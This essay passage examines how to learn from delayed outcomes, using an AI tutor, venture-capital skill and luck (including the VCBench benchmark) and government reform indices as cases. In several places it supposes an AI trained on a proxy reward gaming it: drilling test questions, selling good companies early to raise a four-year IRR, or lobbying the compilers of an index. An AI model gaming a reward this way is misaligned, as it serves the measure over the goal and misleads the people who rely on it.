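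But the tutor would still learn to drill the questions that tend to come up and skip any idea that is useful only in next year's course, as the less successful Air Force professors seem to have done. Its training would also not reward it for leaving students able to work without it or still interested in the subject. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) found that people who had used AI gave up sooner when they had to continue alone, especially if they had used it to get direct answers. Persistence is close to the habits that may explain STAR's effect on earnings, so a tutor could raise scores while weakening the part of education that helps students later. The teachers in STAR were not adjusting every lesson to raise the score, as a trained tutor would, so the favourable evidence from their classrooms may not apply to the tutor.

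The Air Force Academy's design would provide a good test of the quiz-trained tutor. Researchers would randomly assign students to the tutor or to ordinary practice, then take the tutor away and compare grades in a required follow-on course a year later, along with attendance and whether students chose to continue with the subject. The study would need about 6,300 students in each group to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations. If the follow-on grades were good, a developer could use them to train the next version. The same test would suit Silver and Sutton's education agent, which is supposed to teach over several years.

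A test on earnings would need many more students. To detect the 1 percent difference that one year with a good teacher makes, researchers would need about 157,000 students in each group, assuming that the standard deviation of earnings is about as large as the average, as it was in STAR. No school district could supply that many, but a tutor with several million users could. If the students were 12, the researchers would then have to wait 16 years to measure their earnings at 28.

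## Venture investment: can skill be told from luck within a career?

A venture investor makes perhaps two or three investments a year, so the small number of cases limits learning at least as much as the wait for results does.

### The life of a fund

A venture firm raises a fund from pension schemes, universities and wealthy people, and invests it in young companies. The firm usually has about five years to invest the money and ten to twelve years in total to return it (Kaplan and Schoar, 2005, *Private Equity Performance*). Returns often take longer. *Has persistence persisted in private equity?* (Harris, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2023) reports that American venture funds started in 2007 still had 27 percent of their value in unsold holdings at the end of 2020.

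A few companies usually provide most of a venture fund's return. Nanda, Samila and Sorenson (2018), in *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success*, studied American venture investments made between 1961 and 2008. About 20 percent ended in a stock-market listing, the most profitable kind of exit, while the most common outcome was a near-total loss. If a fund has 30 equal stakes and one company returns 50 times its stake, the fund makes a profit even if the other 29 return nothing. But that one success is little evidence of how well the firm chose the other companies.

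### Fifty years of investments

Suppose 5 percent of an ordinary partner's investments become large successes, compared with 10 percent of a skilled partner's. The number of investments needed to tell them apart is roughly

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

where $p_0$ is the ordinary rate and $p_1$ the skilled one. The 1.645 keeps the chance of mistaking an ordinary partner for a skilled one at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of recognising a skilled one. The answer is about 150 investments. That takes 50 years at three a year or 75 years at two, and then the last companies still need time to sell or list.

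The comparison is much less reliable over a normal career. If both partners make 30 investments over ten years, the ordinary one will have at least as many large successes as the skilled one about 31 percent of the time.

An exceptional investor with a 20 percent success rate would need only about 27 investments to stand out, and four large successes would be enough to pass the test. But among 1,000 ordinary partners, about 44 would pass by luck. Anyone who looks for skill by starting with famous investors will include many of those 44.

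### Pooling cases

A firm whose ten partners each make three investments a year makes 150 in five years. Pooling these investments tests whether the firm as a whole is better than average, but it works well only if the partners are about equally good. If two of the ten are skilled and the rest are ordinary, the firm's success rate is 6 percent, and distinguishing that from 5 percent would take about 3,100 investments, or about a century. The assumption of equal skill is doubtful, since Nanda and colleagues cite earlier research that found large, lasting differences between partners at the same firm.

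Companies that a firm backs in the same year share a market, and often an industry, so their results are not fully independent. Even if the correlation between those results were only 0.05, the firm would need about 370 investments, or 12 years' worth, instead of 150.

Someone training an AI model can pool results from different investors much more widely, because the model can learn whether a certain kind of company tends to succeed, whoever backed it, without learning which investors are skilled. This assumes that the pattern holds for investors with different contacts and reputations, and that each company is counted only once, even if it had several investors.

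Even the whole American industry produces few large successes. Chen, Ternasky and colleagues (2025) estimate in *VCBench* that about 5,000 American start-ups a year raised more than $100,000 between 2010 and 2018, and that 1.9 percent of start-ups at this stage become large successes. That is about 95 a year, or about 855 over the nine years. A trainer who wanted twice as many would have to wait or use older companies, which come from a different market.

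### Do good funds stay good?

If skill matters, firms that did well with one fund should tend to do well with the next. Kaplan and Schoar tested this on 746 funds, mostly started before 1995. They compared each fund with the stock market using the public market equivalent (PME). In one of their examples, a fund turns 50 million dollars into 100 million in the three years to March 2000, but the same money in the S&P 500 index would have grown to 103.5 million. The fund's PME is therefore 100/103.5, or 0.97, meaning its investors would have done better with the index.

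They found strong persistence. When a venture fund's PME was 0.10 higher, the PME of the firm's next fund tended to be about 0.07 higher. Later research found flaws in the database they used, but Harris, Kaplan and colleagues confirmed the pattern with better records.

Investors have to decide on a firm's next fund long before its current one has finished. Harris and colleagues therefore ranked each fund against others from the same year twice, once by its final or latest result and once by the figures available when the firm was raising its next fund.

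| How they ranked the previous fund | Chance that a top-quarter fund's successor is also in the top quarter | Successor's average PME after a top-quarter fund | Successor's average PME after a bottom-quarter fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final or latest result | 45.1% | 2.22 | 0.75 |
| Figures available at the time | 33.5% | 1.81 | 1.01 |
| Figures available at the time, successors started after 2000 | 30.4% | 1.37 | 1.05 |

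If performance did not persist, the chance would be 25 percent. Past performance was therefore still informative when investors had to decide, but much less so than it looks in hindsight. After 2000, firms' first funds had an average PME of 1.45, slightly higher than the average for successors of top-quarter funds, though the difference could be due to chance. Among buyout funds, which buy established companies, persistence disappeared after 2000 when judged by the figures available at the time.

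Korteweg and Sørensen (2017), in *Skill and Luck in Private Equity Performance*, tried to separate lasting differences between firms from luck. They estimate that a venture firm at the 75th percentile can expect to return 6.6 percentage points a year more than one at the 25th, but these differences account for only about 3.5 percent of the variance in results. In a simplified version of their model, an investor who expected a firm to return 15 percent a year and then saw one of its funds return 45 percent should raise the estimate to only about 16 percent.

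If a venture firm's first five funds put it in the top quarter for past returns, there is a 37 percent chance that it is also in the top quarter for expected returns. After 50 funds, more than any firm has ever managed, the chance would be only 53 percent. Korteweg and Sørensen conclude that an investor would need to see at least 25 funds to identify the best venture firms with reasonable certainty. A firm that raised a fund every three years would take 75 years to reach 25.

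They also found that some of the apparent persistence comes from overlap between a firm's successive funds. Two successive funds typically overlap by about six years, so a good market helps both. On average across the types of fund they studied, this overlap explained 44 percent of the apparent link between one fund's results and the next. It probably doesn't explain all of it in venture capital, because Harris and colleagues still found persistence when they compared each venture fund with the fund two before it, which overlaps less.

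### Early luck and better deals

Even real persistence in a venture firm's success may not come from good judgement. Nanda and colleagues found that for each additional company that went public among a firm's first ten investments, the share of its later investments that went public was about 1.6 percentage points higher. The years, states, industries and stages in which the firms invested accounted for about half of this association.

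The average success of other firms' investments in the same places and times strongly predicted a firm's early success. The part of its early success that came from being in the right place at the right time was as good a predictor of later success as its early success overall. But when the early winners moved into new industries and regions, they were no better than other firms at choosing promising ones.

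Successful firms gained access to different deals. They began to invest in later rounds, when it is easier to tell how a company is doing, and alongside more investors. Nanda and colleagues also cite evidence that founders accept lower prices from prestigious firms. An early stroke of luck can therefore lead to better deals, which make the firm look skilled.

More cases alone would not solve this credit-assignment problem. A model trained to copy successful firms might learn to invest as they do but not be offered the same deals. Nanda and colleagues could separate the explanations only because they had thousands of investments and a way to isolate the luck.

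### Early figures and how firms influence them

While they wait for exits, investors look at whether a fund's companies have raised more money. Suppose a fund pays 2 million dollars for a fifth of a company, and a new investor later buys shares at a price that values the existing shares at 50 million. The fund can now report its stake as worth 10 million, although it has received no cash. The fund's interim valuation is the sum of these estimates across its companies.

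Funds also report an interim internal rate of return (IRR), the annual growth rate that would turn the money invested into the money returned so far plus the interim valuation. The IRR depends heavily on timing. A stake that triples in two years has an IRR of 73 percent, while one that takes six years to triple has an IRR of 20 percent.

These figures give some indication of a fund's final return. Kaplan and Schoar found a correlation of 0.89 between a fund's reported IRR after five years and its final IRR. But they compared funds from different years, so a boom that lifted every fund from one year would raise the correlation. Rankings within a year are less stable. Harris and colleagues found that only 54 percent of buyout funds in the top quarter at fundraising finished there, and they report a similar pattern for venture funds.

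Firms can also influence the early figures. Gompers (1996) argued in *Grandstanding in the venture capital industry* that young venture firms hurry companies onto the stock market to build a reputation before raising their next fund. In 433 listings, companies backed by young firms were younger than those backed by established firms and sold their shares further below the market price. The young firms also tended to time the listings just before or during their own fundraising. Later work has not always found this pattern.

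Firms can also delay bad news. Chakraborty and Ewens (2018), in *Managing Performance Signals Through Delay*, found that after venture firms finished raising a new fund, their write-offs doubled and they put more money into their weaker companies. This happened at firms with both long and short track records, and it cost their investors money.

Researchers agree less about whether firms exaggerate valuations. Brown, Gredil and Kaplan (2018), in *Do Private Equity Funds Manipulate Reported Returns?*, studied 2,071 buyout and venture funds. They found signs that some weak funds inflate their figures, but these funds were less likely to raise another fund, apparently because investors recognized the inflation. The best funds tended to report conservatively. *Do Private Equity Managers Raise Funds on (Sur)real Returns?* (2019) attributes high interim figures mainly to pressure on managers to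 invest leftover money before they raise more.

Investors such as pension funds check the figures, question managers and can refuse to invest again. An AI model trained on an automatic reward based on IRR after four years would face no such check, and it could earn the reward by selling good companies too early and keeping bad ones on the books.

### Models that pick founders

VCBench is an attempt to test AI models on final results instead. It contains 9,000 profiles of founders, mostly of American companies started between 2010 and 2018. Each profile gives the founder's education and career before starting the company, and the model predicts whether the company succeeded. A company counts as a success if it was sold or listed at more than $500 million, or raised more than $500 million. It counts as a failure if it started with between $100,000 and $4 million and had no exit or substantial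 further funding within eight years.

Chen and colleagues measured precision, the share of a model's picks that succeeded, and recall, the share of successful founders that it picked. They combined these into a score that gives more weight to precision, because bad investments cost money:

$$F_{0.5} = \frac{1.25 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{0.25 \times \text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

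These are results for four of the nine models they tested in 2025:

| Model | Precision | Recall | $F_{0.5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.1% | 3.0% | 11.8% |
| GPT-5 | 53.7% | 4.3% | 16.2% |
| GPT-4o | 29.1% | 16.2% | 25.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% | 69.1% | 15.1% |

In the benchmark, 9 percent of founders succeed, so about 9 percent of random picks would too. In the real world, about 1.9 percent of founders succeed, compared with 5.6 percent of those picked by leading venture firms. GPT-4o picked 16.2 percent of the benchmark's successful founders and, by implication, about 3.9 percent of the unsuccessful ones. If those rates held in the real world, about 7.4 percent of its picks would succeed, still a higher share than for the leading firms.

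That comparison probably makes the model look better than it is. Companies that did moderately well, such as one that raised 50 million dollars and sold for 100 million, fit neither definition, so the model isn't tested on distinguishing them from the big winners. Chen and colleagues also point out that venture firms choose from a different set of companies, since they see only some deals and compete for them. A company that raised 500 million dollars counts as a success even if its investors never get their money back.

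Another risk is that a model identifies the founder and reproduces the known outcome instead of predicting it. To reduce this risk, Chen and colleagues removed names, places and dates from the profiles and replaced each university with its world ranking. They then tested whether models could identify 300 successful founders. With web search, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 77 percent from the original profiles and 15 percent from the edited ones. Without web search, DeepSeek-R1's rate fell from 17 percent to 1.3 percent.

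GPT-4o's precision had been 45.8 percent on profiles that hid only the founder's name, and Chen and colleagues suspect that the model's recognition of founders explains most of the difference. Some recognition may remain, because *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) warns that anonymising text doesn't remove subtler kinds of memory. Even a little recognition could affect the results of a model like DeepSeek-V3, which picked only 3 percent of the successful founders.

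### What a model can learn from a few hundred successes

VCBench also offers a small test of whether models can learn from late results. Ihlamur (2026), in *When Career Data Runs Out*, describes Verifiable-RL, a system trained by reinforcement learning on founders whose results were known. It scored 36.6 percent, the best on the public leaderboard, and was still first when *From Ideas to Actions* (2026) reported the standings in September, with GPT-4o at 25.7 percent. So a model can learn something useful from old results without another ten-year wait, though differences between the systems other than training may explain part of the gap.

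Ihlamur built a simpler model from 28 features of founders' careers. On new profiles it had a precision of 32.8 percent and a recall of 18 percent. Most of its skill came from whether the founder had already sold or listed a company. On his validation data, a rule that picked every founder with such an exit scored 28.9 percent, compared with 30.3 percent for the full model. The 84 percent of successful founders without an earlier exit looked almost the same as those who failed.

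He had only 405 successes, and found that any model more complicated than a sum of separate yes-or-no questions fitted chance patterns in the data. He concludes that there is little more to find in career histories. That may be too pessimistic, since Verifiable-RL scored higher using the same founders' profiles. A few hundred successes are clearly enough to show that past exits matter, but may be too few to show which combinations of experience, industry and timing do.

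A richer description of each company might help. *PHBench* (2026) gives models information from product launches instead of careers. The models then predict whether a start-up will raise a Series A, usually its first large round of venture funding. That result comes much sooner than a sale or listing, but it is one of the early measures that depend on other investors' enthusiasm.

VCBench can't test whether a model would keep working as the market changed, because the profiles have no dates, so a model can't be trained on older companies and tested on newer ones. It also doesn't test whether a founder would accept the investor's money, or whether the investor's advice would help.

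Success rates also leave out the price an investor pays. In Ihlamur's data, founders with one past exit succeeded 22.8 percent of the time, and those with none 8.5 percent. Suppose a million dollars buys 10 percent of a newcomer's company but only 2.5 percent of an experienced founder's, and either company would sell for 500 million dollars if it succeeded. Ignoring later funding rounds, the newcomer's stake is worth 4.25 million dollars on average and the experienced founder's 2.85 million. An investor who followed a model trained to pick winners would choose the experienced founder and make less money on average.

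## Institutional reform: can a few disputed cases teach anything?

Twenty years after a government reforms its courts or its budget system, people may still disagree about whether the reform worked, and the country can't go back and try another. A venture investor, by contrast, can count the money once a fund has paid out. A country might overhaul its civil service once in a generation, so cases are even scarcer than in venture investment, where it takes about 150 investments to tell a skilled partner from an ordinary one.

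### Form and function

Governments and donors usually judge a reform by whether parliament passed the law, whether the new agency exists and how the country scores on an international index. According to Devpolicy's *Confronting capability traps*, donors find it much more attractive to count the inputs they provided or the reforms a government undertook than to find out whether anything works better.

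Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012), in *Looking Like a State*, explain how such measures fail. They distinguish what an institution looks like (its form) from what it does (its function). A government that copies the form of institutions that work elsewhere appears to be modernising, while its services stay as bad as before. They call this isomorphic mimicry. An agency can earn support either by serving people well or by adopting something that experts have declared best practice. If adopting best practice is enough, its staff have little reason to find out what would work locally.

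Their example from Mozambique is a budget system. After its civil war, the country passed new finance laws and introduced a modern electronic system for moving public money. On the standard assessment that donors use, it scored higher than every African country except South Africa and Mauritius. But it averaged a B on the parts of the assessment that cover rules and documents, and a C on the parts that cover what officials do. Its budget documents were exemplary, but there was little reliable information on how the money was spent, and some of the biggest spenders, the state-owned companies, reported little or nothing. Ministry officials said that nobody had asked them what kind of system they needed, and that the new one required management skills they didn't have.

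The gap between B and C doesn't prove mimicry. A law has to exist before anyone can follow it, so a country halfway through a successful reform might get the same grades. India is a clearer case because more time had passed. In 1996 researchers found that 48 percent of teachers in the rural areas they surveyed were absent. From 2001 the government spent more on school buildings, hiring and training, and enrolment rose. When the researchers returned in 2008, their preliminary figure for absence was again 48 percent.

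Measuring function instead of form would be better, but function may change too slowly to guide anyone. Pritchett and colleagues rated countries' government effectiveness on a scale from 1 (Somalia) to 10 (Singapore). Myanmar scored 2.5 sixty years after independence, so it had gained at most 1.5 points, or 0.025 a year. At that pace it would need another 300 years to reach Singapore's level. If a reform made progress 50 percent faster, after ten years the country would be only 0.125 points ahead of where it would have been without the reform, which is probably less than the error in the ratings.

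### The rise and fall of Doing Business

The World Bank's Doing Business index was an early measure that governments openly competed on. From 2003 the Bank asked lawyers, accountants and other specialists how a standard imaginary company, usually in the country's largest city, would register, pay its taxes or get a building permit. It combined the answers into a score and ranked up to 190 countries. Nearly two-thirds of the score came from items on which a lower number was better, such as the days or procedures required.

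*The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators* (2022), by the World Bank's own evaluators, describes how the Bank and governments used the indicators. The Bank celebrated "top reformers" each year, and governments set targets for their own rankings. In 2012 Vladimir Putin ordered his government to raise Russia from 120th place to 20th by 2018. Indonesia aimed for 40th, and India and Morocco for the top 50. Between the 2010 and 2020 editions, the Bank counted 2,960 improvements in 184 economies.

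| Country | Rank, 2010 edition | Rank, 2020 edition | What the evaluators found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 120 | 28 | Rose from 182nd to 26th on construction permits, but some constraints got worse in business surveys |
| India | 133 | 63 | Business groups and foreign investors said they didn't feel the benefits |
| Morocco | 128 | 53 | Economic growth and job growth slowed |
| Rwanda | 67 | 38 | Came fourth in the world for access to credit, but only 12 percent of firms had bank finance for investment |

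These cases have no comparison group, and Morocco might have grown even more slowly without its reforms. But when the evaluators looked across many countries, they also found it hard to reliably link changes in the index to growth, jobs, trade or foreign investment.

Across countries, the index's scores had a correlation of 0.77 with how heavy a burden managers said red tape was. The evaluators also found good evidence that cheaper registration goes with more new firms, and that easier customs procedures go with more trade. In Morocco, the committee set up to improve the country's ranking later took on other reforms. But a government that targeted the index could raise its score without changing much for real companies. In one country that had thoroughly streamlined its construction permits, businesses said they still had to meet an official who expected a bribe.

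The Bank also came under pressure to change the data. In August 2020, the World Bank's *Doing Business Data Irregularities Statement* disclosed reports of irregularities in two editions, and the Bank later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) describe how the index team approved a final report in October 2017 that ranked China 85th, down from 78th. China had improved, but similar countries had improved more. Chinese officials had been complaining about their ranking for months, and the Bank was negotiating with its members, including China, over new capital.

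Aides to the Bank's president asked how China would rank if the team added Hong Kong's data. The team's leaders eventually looked for items that were open to argument and changed three of them. China's score rose by nearly a point, which put it back in 78th place. The investigators wrote that the Bank's chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, had become directly involved. She said she disagreed "fundamentally" with their findings about her role, according to *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings*. Two years after the changes to China's data, the team altered Saudi Arabia's data to move it past Jordan on the list of top improvers. The Bank's board released the investigators' report on 16 September 2021, and the World Bank (2021) ended the index the same day.

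An AI adviser rewarded for a country's rank on the index could have learned to recommend whatever reforms the index counted, or to lobby the people who compiled it. The Bank's evaluators now advise against using such indices as explicit goals.

### Sierra Leone after eleven years

Some researchers have avoided relying on an index by assigning communities to a programme at random and then waiting. GoBifo ("move forward" in Krio), a programme in Sierra Leone, tried to make village government more democratic. In *Long-Run Effects of Aid*, Casey, Glennerster and colleagues (2023) followed 236 communities, half of which had been chosen by lottery in 2005 to join the programme. Each chosen community got about $5,000 for small projects such as latrines and community centres, and about six months of help from trained staff. Villagers had to set up a development committee that included women and young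 men. Running small projects together was meant to make people better at acting together afterwards.

The researchers measured the effects in 2009 and again in 2016. They give them in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Effect in 2009 | Effect in 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Running projects (committees, bank accounts, plans) | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| Local public goods | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Economic activity | 0.38 | 0.24 |
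| Institutions (trust, inclusion, collective action and others) | 0.03 | 0.07 |

In both 2009 and 2016, GoBifo villages had one more of 12 standard facilities in working order than the other villages. The difference in committees shrank. GoBifo villages were about 40 percentage points more likely to have one in 2009, but only 17 points more likely in 2016, so counting committees in 2009 would have been a poor way to judge the program's lasting effect.

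Critics of the 2009 results had argued that institutions change slowly and that four years was too short. The 2016 effect on institutions is statistically significant, but it would move an average village only from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. The effect may not have grown, since it was 0.09 in 2009 and 0.07 in 2016 on the measures that the researchers collected in the same way both times. They also tested directly how well the institutions worked by inviting every village to compete for a $2,500 grant. GoBifo villages wrote no better proposals than the others and were no more likely to win.

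Even with random assignment, people can disagree about what such data mean. Casey, Glennerster and Miguel (2011) wrote down in advance which outcomes they would test. In *Reshaping Institutions*, they show that without this plan they could have used the early data to tell two opposite stories about the effect on institutions, one positive and one negative, both wrong. Other economists later reanalysed the same data with more flexible methods and found some early gains.

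### What the experts expected

Before analysing the 2016 data, Casey and colleagues asked 126 people to forecast the results. They included policymakers in Sierra Leone, aid agency staff, academics and students. On average they predicted an effect of 0.22 on infrastructure and economic activity, and the actual effect was 0.20. For institutions they predicted 0.10, and the actual effect was 0.07.

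The forecasters disagreed more than the averages suggest. Policymakers and students in Sierra Leone expected an effect on institutions of about 0.25, nearly four times too high, while 11 of the 23 academics predicted exactly zero. The Sierra Leoneans may have been optimistic partly because they were unfamiliar with standard deviations. The researchers randomly chose some of the experts to see the 2009 results, and those experts made better forecasts about institutions. Averaging a varied panel's forecasts and showing the panel early results both seem to help, at least in this case.

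The experts made their worst forecast about an outcome that involved no long delay. They expected 36 percent of the villages outside GoBifo to enter the grant competition, but 98 percent did, and nobody had predicted anything close to that. As in Tetlock's study of forecasts up to 25 years ahead, accuracy depended on the subject as well as the delay. Casey and colleagues don't know how to tell in advance which forecasts to trust.

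### Moving to Opportunity

Waiting longer changed the verdict on institutions very little in Sierra Leone, but it completely changed the verdict on Moving to Opportunity, an American housing experiment. The experiment did not reform any institution, but it shows how an evaluation can go wrong even after a decade. Between 1994 and 1998, about 4,600 families in poor public housing in five cities entered a lottery. Some won a voucher they could use only in a low-poverty neighbourhood, some won an ordinary housing voucher, and the rest got neither.

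In *Long-Term Neighborhood Effects on Low-Income Families* (2013), Ludwig, Duncan and colleagues looked at the families 10 to 15 years after they joined. The adults were in better physical and mental health, but the researchers detected no effect on their economic circumstances or on young people's schooling. These results suggested that neighbourhoods might matter little for economic success.

The children who had moved youngest were not yet old enough to have meaningful earnings. *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children* (Chetty, Hendren and Katz, 2016) later used tax records to follow them into adulthood. Children who were under 13 when their families used the restricted voucher to move had annual incomes $3,477 higher than the control group's average of $11,270, a gain of 31 percent. They were also more likely to go to college. For those who moved as teenagers, the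 effects were slightly negative, perhaps because the move disrupted their lives.

Splitting a disappointing result into subgroups will often turn up one that did well by chance, but there was good reason to split this one by age. Other research had suggested that the number of childhood years spent in a neighbourhood matters. The gains also shrank as the age at moving rose. A policymaker who had relied on the earlier findings might have ended a programme that was working for the youngest children, because neither adults' earnings nor young people's schooling was a good surrogate for what those children would earn.

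### Building a comparison for one country

Most reforms have no lottery. If one country or state makes a change, researchers can sometimes build a comparison by synthetic control. They take places that did not make the change and look for a weighted mixture of them that closely matches the reformer's record beforehand. The estimated effect in year *t* is

$$\hat\tau_t = Y_{1t} - \sum_j w_j Y_{jt}$$

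where $Y_{1t}$ is the reformer's result, $Y_{jt}$ is the result in comparison place *j*, and the weights $w_j$ are zero or more and add up to 1. In the best-known application, the economists Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller studied a tobacco-control programme that California began after a vote in 1988. A mixture of five other states, mostly Utah, Nevada and Montana, matched California's earlier cigarette sales well. By 2000 Californians were buying about 26 fewer packs per person a year than the mixture implied.

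Researchers check whether such a gap could be chance by repeating the calculation for each comparison place, as if it had made the change. California stood out from all 38 comparison states, which would happen by luck about one time in 39. If only 12 countries resembled the reformer, even the clearest possible result would happen by luck one time in 13, or about 8 percent of the time, which fails the usual 5 percent standard.

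The method also needs an outcome that every place being compared recorded in the same way for years before the change. Cigarette sales are ideal, but few countries have such records of how well their courts or ministries work. The method doesn't shorten the wait or settle which outcome matters. It estimates the effect of a reform as a whole, so a government that changed pay scales, recruitment and management together would not learn which change had helped.

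### Small steps

Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock recommend problem-driven iterative adaptation, a different way to learn from a single case. Reformers start with a problem that local people want solved, try a small change, find out quickly whether it helped, and adjust. In Mozambique, officials might have started with clinics that got their money late instead of with a new finance law.

This approach can turn one reform into many cases. Suppose half of all payments to clinics arrive on time, and a simpler form would raise that to 70 percent. A ministry with 200 clinics could give the new form to a random half of them and would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement within months. It could then test another change. Officials would also be measuring on-time payment, which clinics care about and which is harder to fake with a new law or organisation chart.

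But on-time payment is still an early measure. The ministry might have paid the clinics sooner by making schools wait, or the money might arrive promptly and do nothing for patients. Quick feedback also discourages changes that make things worse at first. A new recruitment exam might leave posts empty for two years before it produced better officials, and a team that reviewed its progress every three months would probably drop the exam.

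GoBifo did not follow this method, but it relied on a similar hope that people would learn by managing small projects. In 2009 the feedback on those projects looked excellent. It was a good guide to whether the buildings would last, but a poor guide to whether villages would govern themselves differently. Pritchett and colleagues themselves observe that few small local successes have changed a whole system. They note that Grameen Bank has done a great deal for its members without fundamentally changing Bangladesh's financial system.

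### AI advisers and simulated citizens

Developers could test policies on simulated people instead. In *LLM Economist* (2025), Karten and colleagues had a language model propose income-tax rates for up to 100 simulated workers, also played by language models, whose incomes and backgrounds resembled those in American census data. The simulated workers' total welfare was higher under the model's rates than under a standard formula from tax economics, but real people may respond to taxes differently.

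A stricter test would be to ask an AI adviser to forecast the long-run results of real trials before anyone has analysed them, as Casey and colleagues did with their experts. The average expert forecast for infrastructure would be hard to beat, since it was off by only 0.014 standard deviations. Forecasts of whether villagers would apply for a grant left far more room for improvement.
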